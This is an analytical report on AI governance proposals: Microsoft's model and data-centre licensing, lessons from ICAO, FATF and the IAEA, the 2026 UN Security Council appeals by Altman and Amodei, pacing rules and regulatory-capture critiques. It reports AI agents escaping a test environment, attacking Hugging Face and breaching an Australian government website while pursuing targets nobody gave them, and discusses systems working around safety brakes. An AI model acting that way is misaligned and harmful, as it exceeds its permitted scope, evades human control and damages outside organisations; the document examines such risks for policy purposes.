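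## Microsoft: licensing at home and lessons from existing agencies

In May 2023, three days after OpenAI's founders called for an authority like the IAEA, Microsoft proposed requiring developers to tell a government before starting a large training run. This would give some warning to anyone deciding whether AI should slow down. *Governing AI*, by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), proposes that the United States license both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Smith presented the ideas as Microsoft's own, so they are better evidence of company policy than Altman's interviews or Hassabis's personal essay.

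Microsoft's international proposals came a year later and were much looser. Governments would agree on standards, enforce them at home and exchange information, without a new agency above them.

### A licence for the model

Smith divided AI into three layers: applications, models and the infrastructure underneath. He thought existing law could handle most applications. For example, laws against discrimination in mortgage lending still apply when a bank uses AI. For a small class of "highly capable" models, he endorsed Altman's call for licensing and asked for a new American regulator to run it. The endorsement was hardly independent, since OpenAI was "closely partnered with Microsoft", as Fortune (2023) put it.

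Under Smith's plan, a licensed developer would notify the regulator before a large training run and look for dangerous or surprising abilities. The developer's staff and outside experts would test the model before release, with several checkpoints along the way. The regulator would at first use training compute to define which models are covered, then switch to a measure of capability "in short order", because better algorithms make compute a poor guide.

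The licence would cover development as well as deployment. This goes further than the restrictions in OpenAI's 2023 post or Hassabis's release tests, because a regulator that could refuse a licence at an early checkpoint could stop a model before its developer finished it. But like Altman, Smith set no limit on the size of a model.

Smith defended licensing before a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. His written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), supported a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included licences and an independent oversight body. In person, he called licensing "indispensable" in high-risk cases and compared it to a driving licence, according to Quartz. He said companies could not make a model available until they passed "through that gate".

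The comparison fits his own blueprint poorly, because people need a driving licence to drive a car but not to build one. Smith may only have wanted a simple image for the senators, but a law based on it would leave training unregulated.

Smith's suggested first step was also much weaker than a licence. Companies bidding for federal contracts would declare that they followed standards based on the voluntary AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute. He argued that it is "better to learn to walk before trying to run". Such a declaration is quick to introduce, but it relies on the company's word.

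### A licence for the data centre

Smith did not think a regulator could enforce model licences by watching developers alone. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster of specialised chips, so he wanted the operators of those clusters to hold licences too. They would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design. After that, they would have continuing duties:

- protect the models they host, and share intelligence about threats with developers and the regulator;
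- check who is using a model, at least for sensitive uses;
- possibly report computing use that looks like a large training run;
- help to enforce export controls;
- be able to step in when an AI system that runs a power grid or other critical infrastructure misbehaves.

Smith took the idea from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their clients are and watch for suspicious transactions. He called his version KY3C, for customer, cloud and content. Developers would have to "know their cloud" by using only licensed data centres, and AI-generated pictures and videos would carry labels so the public could recognise them.

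In banking, the main way around such rules is to split a large payment into small ones. A developer could do the same with compute. If providers had to report any customer that used 10^26 operations, a developer could rent 4 × 10^25 from each of three companies and train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 in total, and no provider would have to report it. The regulator could catch this only by setting the reporting level well below the licensing threshold and adding up the reports. That would cover many ordinary customers, who may not want a government to know how much computing they buy.

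Under this system, Microsoft would have needed licences as a developer and as a data-centre operator, and it would have helped to police customers, some of whom compete with it. It had built a supercomputer in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips, exclusively for OpenAI to develop its models. GPT-4 ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft sold other companies access to it. Microsoft also develops its own models.

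In that role, Microsoft might have to turn away a paying customer that lacked a licence, and it would learn early which rivals were planning large training runs. A regulator would need rules to keep that information from Microsoft's own AI teams. The regulator would also find it hard to punish Microsoft, because suspending a large data centre's licence could interrupt service to thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong. Fines or a ban on new training runs would be easier to use.

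Smith said a licensed operator would not have to be a large cloud company like Microsoft. Developers would have several vendors to choose from, or could build and license their own facilities. This partly answers the criticism that licensing protects large firms, though a small operator would still have to pay for the security.

### Checking a machine and checking a state

Smith also wanted "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure. He compared them to Elisha Otis's elevator brake, which caught the car when Otis had its cable cut in front of a crowd in 1854. Developers would have to build in a way to switch the system off, operators would test it regularly, and the data centre would provide a second means of intervention. Smith thought it should be "provable" that people stayed in control, though this was not a proposal for verification.

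Smith himself raised the objection that a system more capable than people might work around its brakes. He replied that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found them unable to do so. Those tests offered some reassurance about the models of early 2023, and he accepted that testing had to continue.

Proving that a brake works perfectly would verify only a property of one machine. A government that has agreed to limit its AI needs to know whether other governments are keeping to the limit, and a demonstration on a declared system doesn't provide any information about undeclared ones. The same distinction applies to Mustafa Suleyman's writing at Microsoft about containment and "humanist superintelligence". Even if Microsoft could prove that it had contained its own superintelligence, China would still want to know what else was running in American data centres.

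### Functions instead of an agency

Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) grew out of a workshop in October 2023, where the company asked outside experts what lessons existing institutions offer for governing AI. The experts studied ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC and a group of financial bodies. These included the money-laundering watchdog FATF; the Basel Committee, which writes standards for banks; and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system.

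Smith and his co-author, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton, concluded that which functions AI needed mattered more than which institution it should copy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the wider search for a single institution had also faded by March 2024.

| Function Microsoft recommends | Existing models | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and manage severe global risks | IAEA, Financial Stability Board | Notice of powerful models in development, shared between governments |
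| Set standards and help countries apply them | ICAO, IAEA, FATF, Basel Committee, Financial Stability Board | Common tests from a network of national AI safety institutes; a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies |
| Build scientific consensus | IPCC | Joint research priorities and reports on the state of the science |
| Widen access to technology | CERN, IAEA | Shared computing and training in AI skills |

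For the most severe risks, Microsoft proposed that countries in the network sign an international agreement requiring developers to notify their home government before training a highly capable model. Cloud providers would separately report customers that used very large amounts of compute. Governments would compare the developers' notifications with the cloud providers' reports, across borders if necessary. Later, they could require safety tests and license the cloud providers, which would serve only developers with the right approvals.

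Comparing reports is a sound idea, and it resembles the way the IAEA checks a state's accounts against the agency's own measurements. In the earlier example of a training run using 30,000 chips for 100 days, the provider may not know exactly how hard the chips worked, but it knows that they could not have done more than about 2.6 × 10^26 operations. If the developer declared only 5 × 10^25, it would be claiming to have used about 19% of the capacity it paid for, and it should be asked to explain why.

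The method fails when one company is both developer and provider. If Microsoft trains a model in its own data centre, both reports come from Microsoft. The IAEA faces a similar problem because states keep their own accounts, so it sends inspectors. Microsoft's plan would leave any inspection to the home government.

Microsoft chose direct oversight by home governments because it thought this would ease fears that inspectors might leak sensitive information. Harack and colleagues also treat leaks as a serious obstacle, so the plan might be easier to negotiate than one with foreign inspectors. But a government in an AI race has a motive to be lenient with its own companies, and a stronger one to keep quiet about its military projects. Other countries would have to trust its reports.

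The plan would verify that developers had given notice and, later, that they had met safety standards. It would not limit AI development, but governments could build on its reporting system if they ever agreed to cap training runs, since they would already know about most of the large ones.

It also has a geographical gap. The book calls for "impermeable" safety rules, citing a 2023 article by Suleyman and Ian Bremmer for the term. But developers outside the participating countries could choose whether to notify one of them, so unless China joined, the rules would be impermeable only in America and friendly countries.

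### How aviation does it

ICAO is probably the closest model for Microsoft's plan. Its founding treaty dates from 1944, and it has 193 member states. In a chapter of the Microsoft book, the aviation lawyers David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain how it sets standards. A technical panel drafts a standard, a commission of 19 specialists reviews it, and ICAO's council of 36 states must then adopt it by a two-thirds majority. The standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object within three months. A state can deviate by registering a "difference", but other states may eventually refuse its aircraft.

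Each country then writes the standard into its own law. ICAO audits whether countries have done this and publishes the results, but national regulators, not ICAO, audit airlines and airports. ICAO also cannot ground an unsafe aircraft, so individual countries had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX when it proved dangerous.

Countries, especially those with large markets, also impose the real penalties. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found, after its own audit, that Mexico fell short of ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not add new ones, and American airlines could not sell seats on Mexican flights under their own flight codes. The restrictions lasted until September 2023, when Mexico regained its safety rating with American technical help.

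An ICAO for AI would therefore examine whether the United States had a law requiring someone to test OpenAI's and Microsoft's models, and whether a competent regulator enforced it, rather than test the models itself. This could be useful, since a company's promises mean little in a country that never checks them. But if the audit found American law inadequate, other countries would have to impose the penalty. Mexico had good reason to fix its regulator, because it wanted to regain full access to the American market. Losing access to Mexico's market would worry the United States less, though a threat from the whole EU might be more effective.

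Aviation has another advantage that AI lacks. Every country with an airport has an interest in the safety of foreign aircraft, and crashes are hard to hide. Even so, ICAO is often slow. When it took too long to address carbon emissions from aircraft, the EU created its own scheme and applied it to foreign airlines. ICAO then produced a compromise, but China and Russia declined to join its voluntary first phase.

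FATF shows that a body can be powerful without a treaty. It publishes lists of countries that fail to meet its standards, and banks elsewhere then charge clients from those countries more and delay their transactions. The political scientist Julia Morse, who wrote the book's comparative chapter, says this has been extremely effective. Cloud companies could apply similar pressure in AI by refusing large amounts of compute to developers from badly rated countries. That would work best against countries without large data centres of their own, but those countries are seldom at the frontier of AI.

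Morse also explains why the IAEA's inspections are hard to copy. States without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for nuclear technology they could not otherwise get. The United States and China already have advanced AI, so an AI inspectorate has little to offer them except the right to inspect each other.

### Has Microsoft ever asked for an international agency?

Microsoft has called for a new agency at home. Its 2024 recommendations for international governance go beyond informal coordination, because they include an agreement between governments with duties for companies. They do not include an international regulator, and national governments would issue all licences and impose all penalties.

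An update that September changed little. In *Global governance*, Smith and Crampton (2024) reported that people they had consulted wanted a mixture of old and new institutions, including the safety institutes and a series of AI summits. They thought the United Nations was well placed to build consensus and make the process inclusive, but did not call for it to carry out inspections.

Under its internal *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft checks its most capable models for early signs of high-risk abilities and looks more closely if it finds any. This overlaps with the risk assessment that Smith wanted as a condition of a licence, but in 2023 he did not want to leave such matters to companies' "good judgment and self-restraint alone".

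Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's plan in July 2026, which suggests that Microsoft still accepts outside testing in principle. The plan fits Microsoft's earlier position well because both start with an American body.

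## The appeals to the UN Security Council in September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei took their concerns to the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every member state. Amodei asked for a way for states to verify each other's commitments on AI, a request company leaders seldom make. At the same meeting, the United States rejected any new global structure to control AI.

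The appeals followed a summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computers. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister said that another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Also in July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei used the letter's phrase in an essay on 12 September.

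### Amodei's plan to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and that the agents in the attack on Hugging Face had pursued targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

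Amodei had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

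1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

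Anthropic immediately pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access, and Nolan (2026) reported the pledge the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The limit in the plan resembles the yearly cap on capability growth that OpenAI's founders mentioned in 2023. But the word "unchecked" is open to interpretation, because a company could argue that progress its evaluators had examined was no longer unchecked. Amodei also wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

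### What the two men asked for

Altman talked mostly about who should make decisions about AI. He told the Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that accountable governments should shape them. He warned that people could lose control of AI, and that no person, company or country should use it to impose a worldview on everyone else. According to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he added that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology. He was probably referring to nuclear weapons.

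Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). An OpenAI executive had told reporters the day before that Altman would also urge governments to adopt benchmarks for AI capabilities and for companies' safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*.

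Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and promised that it would do so again. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary". ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace. The releases didn't break any promise, because neither company had said what pace it would keep to.

Amodei's requests were more specific. Zee News gives the fullest account of them:

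- narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control;
- a system for notifying countries of AI incidents that threaten global security;
- evaluation and verification systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

In 2023 Anthropic had asked the Council for much less. Jack Clark, one of its founders, said the most useful step was to develop ways of testing AI systems for capabilities, misuse and safety flaws (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*). Governments can use such tests to learn what a model can do, but not to check whether another government is keeping a promise.

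The evidence for the verification request is somewhat weak because Zee News paraphrases Amodei instead of quoting him. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, report only that he wanted countries to work out how to verify what models can do, which is closer to what Clark wanted. The two accounts are compatible if he mentioned both, as Zee News reports.

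Verification also requires something to verify, and the only commitment Amodei named was the ban on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any method, and it has no inspectors. A ban that mentioned AI would mainly add duties concerning companies and their customers. For example, a state might have to make sure that models built on its territory refuse to help with a pathogen. Other states could check this fairly easily by testing the models, but could not easily check a military laboratory that secretly ran its own copy.

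The Council could impose such duties without waiting for a treaty. Its resolution 1540 of 2004 obliges every state to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But that resolution has no inspectors either, and each government decides how to carry it out.

### An agency, a limit or a penalty?

Borenstein and Peltz write that both men wanted governments to set controls that would prevent AI from becoming too powerful to rein in. None of the specific requests in the news reports amounts to a limit on development, although this broader aim sounds like one.

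| Requests reported from the session | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Yes | Yes, for tests of misuse and loss of control |
| Incident reporting | Yes, through secure channels | Yes, for threats to global security |
| Verification between states | No | Yes |
| Limit | No, only a promise of restraint | On use for biological weapons, but not on development |
| New international agency | No | No |
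| Consequences for a breach | No | No |

It is surprising that Altman did not call for an agency, since he had suggested something like an IAEA in February and an organisation able to slow frontier development in June. The IAEA already reports violations to the Security Council, so he could easily have made the comparison there.

Amodei had also called for stronger measures elsewhere. In June he wrote that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His September essay called for limits on the rate of progress, which were not among his reported requests to the Council.

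The two men may have thought that a bigger request would fail. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, and the United States can veto any binding resolution. If that was their reasoning, starting with agreements that every country might accept was sensible. But it also meant that governments could agree with nearly everything they heard without having to accept any inspections.

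### How anyone could check the pace

Amodei writes in his essay that companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe, but two honest evaluators could easily disagree about what is adequate. If governments did agree to pace AI, inspectors would need a more precise standard.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a possible American law for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic began a trial with a 14-day wait, which gives its researchers time to study the new model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

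How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model helps. Suppose a company needs 180 days to build the next model with its old AI, but only 120 if the new one helps from the start. With a 90-day wait, it does half the work in the first 90 days and the other half in 60, for a total of 150 days. A 14-day wait adds less than five days to the 120. A company would have a strong reason to secretly ignore the 90-day rule, because it would finish five models in the time an honest rival took to finish four.

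To catch the cheat, an evaluator would need to know when training ended, whether the model counts as much more capable, and what the company then used it for. The last is the hardest to establish. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that, under a related rule, auditors would have to tell which interactions with an AI are helping to automate AI research. A request to fix faulty code, for example, could be routine maintenance, permitted safety work or part of the next training run.

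Evaluators inside the company are well placed to check whether it obeyed, because they can read the records and talk to staff. An inspector who counts chips would see the same data centre running at the same load either way. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as writing that embedded evaluators "can check at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

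He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. But bank supervisors have state authority, while METR can enter Anthropic only because the company agreed. Amodei's proposed law would require every frontier company to admit evaluators. Even then, the evaluators might miss a project that a company hid from its ordinary employees.

The arrangement would be much harder to extend to rival states. An evaluator from METR could satisfy Beijing about Anthropic only if Beijing trusted METR, and Washington would want someone it trusted inside the Chinese laboratories. Both governments would also worry that evaluators with the same access as employees would take what they learned back home. Evaluators embedded at companies would not see military projects.

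Harack and colleagues thought verification hardware and checks on chips were still about five years from being ready. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. Governments could begin this work before they agree on a limit.

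Amodei's outline would also let regulators block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute, according to Diario TI, but proposes no values for the thresholds.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly and have independent assessors enforce the limit. Its example is a rule that a company must incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would still incur a total risk of about 11%. Assessors would also have to agree on a probability that nobody can measure directly. The project concedes that such a system would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to run competently.

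### The answers to the companies

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. He said "the race is not a law of nature; it is the product of choices", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. It also reports that he urged governments to create binding international frameworks, which is more than either chief executive reportedly requested.

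Altman partly agreed with Bengio, telling the same meeting that OpenAI was not locked in a race that kept it from slowing down. In June he and Pachocki had written that competition was hard for anyone to escape alone. Both statements may be true, depending on how long the delay is. Bengio is right about short delays, since a leading company can probably hold back a model for six weeks. Accepting a two-year lag behind its competitors would be far harder.

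The most important answer came from the United States, which rejected the appeals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure", Borenstein and Peltz report. He wanted governments to share best practices and build their own expertise. He also argued "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express.

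Suleyman and Schmidt had said something similar in 2023, but they wanted an international panel to provide that understanding. Kratsios's argument is also weaker against verification than against detailed regulation, because evaluators with access to models would help governments understand them. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a global body that Washington refused to join would have no access to their data centres.

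China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He asked countries to give "equal importance to development and security". A new agency would be compatible with these positions, but in his reported remarks he didn't commit China to admitting inspectors.

Amodei's plan is difficult for China to accept. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The IAEA offers countries technology in return for inspections, but Amodei would ask China to accept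 checks while the United States kept withholding the technology.

His reason is that a slowdown uses up the American lead. If American companies were eight months ahead and took an extra year to reach some level of capability, a Chinese developer that kept its pace would get there four months before them. Export controls might slow China enough to prevent that. If they didn't, Amodei could get his extra year or two without losing the lead only if China agreed to slow down too. So the third step of his plan may matter more than its position at the end suggests.

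The French and British ministers were the most receptive. France had convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the international community must now regulate AI as it once regulated the atom. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the company leaders, who he said "are telling us in stark terms" that they cannot prevent disaster alone. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards.

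The G20 brings together the largest economies, including the United States and China. It cannot make law, and its statements normally need every member's agreement. Miliband's plan could produce common tests if the United States cooperated, but it could not by itself create an inspectorate.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the world needed open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). His company had defended itself against OpenAI's agents with a Chinese AI model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. If he is right, international standards that pushed developers towards tighter restrictions could also take useful tools away from defenders.

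### After the session

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House the next day. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Before the visit, the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for taking steps to set up an incident hotline with China and encourage further cooperation.

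The hotline came closest to meeting one of his requests, though the two governments arranged it themselves, outside the UN. It could help prevent a misunderstanding if an American agent broke into a Chinese network. But each government would choose what to report, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily have helped Australia learn about the agent on its website.

Anthropic acted on its own in the meantime. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord had encouraged other companies to take similar steps. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. He also said that self-regulation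 was not enough, because one company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

Amodei's November proposals were for American law and included the power to block training, which his reported requests to the Council had not. He still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and said he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

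## Why critics call the proposals self-interested

In September 2026, US Vice President JD Vance said he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and thought it came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. Other critics had been suspicious since 2023, but they disagree about what the companies stand to gain. Some think the companies want rules that would cripple smaller rivals. Others suspect that the companies talk about superintelligence to distract people from the harm AI does now, ask for a global agency to delay national laws, or offer safety tests so that they can keep building.

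### What regulatory capture means

Critics often call this regulatory capture. In the classic account, given by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms support strict rules because the rules keep new competitors out. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports that most commentators on AI use the term in this sense. The paper defines capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a weak law won by lobbying also counts as capture if it harms the public, but a policy that benefits the public does not, even if the company that lobbied for it profits greatly.

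*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who realise how little they know ask AI experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies the law would cover.

### Rules that small rivals cannot afford

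In late 2023, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund, accused some large companies of hyping up fear to avoid competing with open-source software. In his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he wrote that they wanted to create licences and reporting rules that "pull up the ladder" behind them.

Much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, security and lawyers. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, a 2026 letter in his newsletter, Ng compares this to the American states that require hundreds of hours of training before someone may braid hair for money.

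Licensing might exclude open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, even if their developers could afford the cost. Amodei has argued that once a developer releases the parameters, it can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). He is right, but if a licence required developers to be able to do those things, no open model could qualify, which would benefit companies that keep their models closed.

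In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to Futurism. He feared that a small number of companies would end up controlling AI. According to The Decoder, he later made the same charge against Anthropic, after the company reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight.

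These critics have interests too. Meta was giving away open models when LeCun wrote his post, and Ng invests in AI companies. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs start-ups, published an op-ed claiming that "the true purpose is to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of this kind, citing both LeCun and Andreessen Horowitz. The critics' interests don't make the accusation false, but anyone who disregards a company's argument because the company would profit from it has the same reason to disregard the investors' arguments.

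Ng's case also depends on his view that the danger is tiny. To illustrate how one might estimate the risk of human extinction, he multiplies three guesses: a 0.1% chance that a leading AI system goes rogue with a goal that involves wiping out humanity, a 1% chance that other AI systems fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a 1% chance that it gains the means to kill everyone. The result is one in 10 million over a century. He admits that his assumptions are debatable, and the result is very sensitive to them. With 10% at each step, the risk would be one in 1,000, or 10,000 times higher, which would justify some expensive regulation.

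In 2026 critics extended the accusation to Amodei's plan for slowing down. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* accepts that he may have good intentions but argues that his rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". This argument is more convincing against expensive procedures than against a limit on capability. If every company had to stop at the same level of capability, those behind Anthropic could catch up.

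The companies' recent conduct towards open models is mixed. In July 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a letter, promoted by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, in support of open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The signatories warned against premature restrictions, TechRadar reports. Signing it is hard to reconcile with a plan to regulate open models out of existence, although a company could later argue that a particular restriction is no longer premature. Three days after Huang promoted the letter, Amodei called for mandatory safety tests and tighter controls on distillation.

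### Superintelligence and the harm AI does now

Researchers who study AI's effects on workers and minorities, such as Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, have long objected that talk of superintelligence distracts from what AI companies are already doing. Some critics who want much lighter regulation agree. In his 2023 post, LeCun complained that hypothetical dangers were diverting attention from worker exploitation and data theft, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). Ng told the Senate that Congress and the White House had "limited bandwidth" for AI and might neglect products that were already risky.

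*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on addiction to AI and the loss of skills, calls this a triage problem, since policymakers have to decide which harms to deal with first. The industry is one of the groups trying to influence that decision, and it has a lot to gain if superintelligence comes first. Rules about a future system cost it nothing today, while rules about training data or working conditions would cost it money immediately.

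The companies could also gain authority. If the greatest danger comes from a machine that nobody has built yet, the people trying to build it seem like the natural experts. The AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded, complains that the American government agreed to regulate AI in close coordination with the industry and to follow "industry-centered expertise". Whittaker has written that the companies control so many of the tools of AI research that they "make the water in which AI research swims". One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that, in a small group of people at a conference who were very critical of corporate influence, a large share had at some point been affiliated with DeepMind.

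But legislators can address future risks without neglecting present ones. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), Ng himself describes how the EU's AI Act covers both software that sorts job applications and the developers of large general models, though he disliked the rules for developers.

It has also become harder to say which risks are hypothetical, because a warning about AI and cyberattacks that looked like a distraction might look like common sense a few months later. In 2023 Ng told the Senate that if AI made security flaws easier to find, defenders would have the advantage. In his 2026 letter he still expected that in the long run, but he worried about the period before defenders could repair everything. Anthropic's Mythos model had become so good at finding flaws that he wrote, "This time round, there is actually a legitimate risk". He welcomed a White House order under which companies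 could voluntarily share their models with the government.

### An agency that may never exist

Until governments agree to create a global agency, a company gives up very little by asking for one. In the meantime, the company can look responsible and tell national legislators that the problem needs an international solution.

Whether this strategy benefits a company depends on how it affects national law. Suppose a national law would cost a company $1 billion and has a 50% chance of passing, while a global agency would cost it $10 billion and has a 2% chance of ever existing. If the company campaigns for the agency and raises its chances to 3%, the company's expected costs rise by $100 million. If the campaign also persuades some legislators to wait, so that the national law's chances fall to 30%, the company saves an expected $200 million and comes out ahead. If the campaign has no effect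 on the national law, the company is left with the added $100 million. The accusation therefore needs evidence that calls for a global body delay national laws, or at least that the companies use them for that purpose.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing tech executives' manifestos, thinks it is a mistake to let the AI industry design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions are. He points instead to existing laws. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites the former regulator Lina Khan, who pointed out that the US Federal Trade Commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. The agency could begin without a treaty or even a new law.

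The companies have a fairly good defence against the charge that they were using a global body as an excuse to do nothing at home, because in 2023 Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith both asked for an American licensing agency. Altman's later record weakens his defence, since he opposed compulsory vetting in the US in 2025 and revived the IAEA comparison nine months later. The AI Now Institute likewise points out that the industry readily advises governments, yet large parts of it opposed SB 1047, a narrow California bill.

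### Tests that let development continue

People who want a pause or a treaty have almost the opposite complaint from Ng's. They think the danger is real and the companies are offering much too little. Jacob Coxon, who worked for three years on the early stages of model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*.

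A company that passes a safety test can train a larger model, which a verified limit might forbid. The tests may also give it some legal protection. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told Amodei and Altman to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He suspected that a company with official approval would be harder to sue.

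The reliability of tests also depends on who runs them. Karpf asks who would pay the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who works alongside Anthropic's employees, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of those jobs. If the evaluators earn as much as the employees, he expects the money to come from Anthropic's funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

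That September, TechRadar pointed out that none of the companies that supported Amodei's plan had named a model it would delay, or said whether slowing down meant an extra week of tests or six months between models. This was a good criticism until Anthropic postponed its next big training run by two months, though that delay is still very short compared with what the treaty campaigners want.

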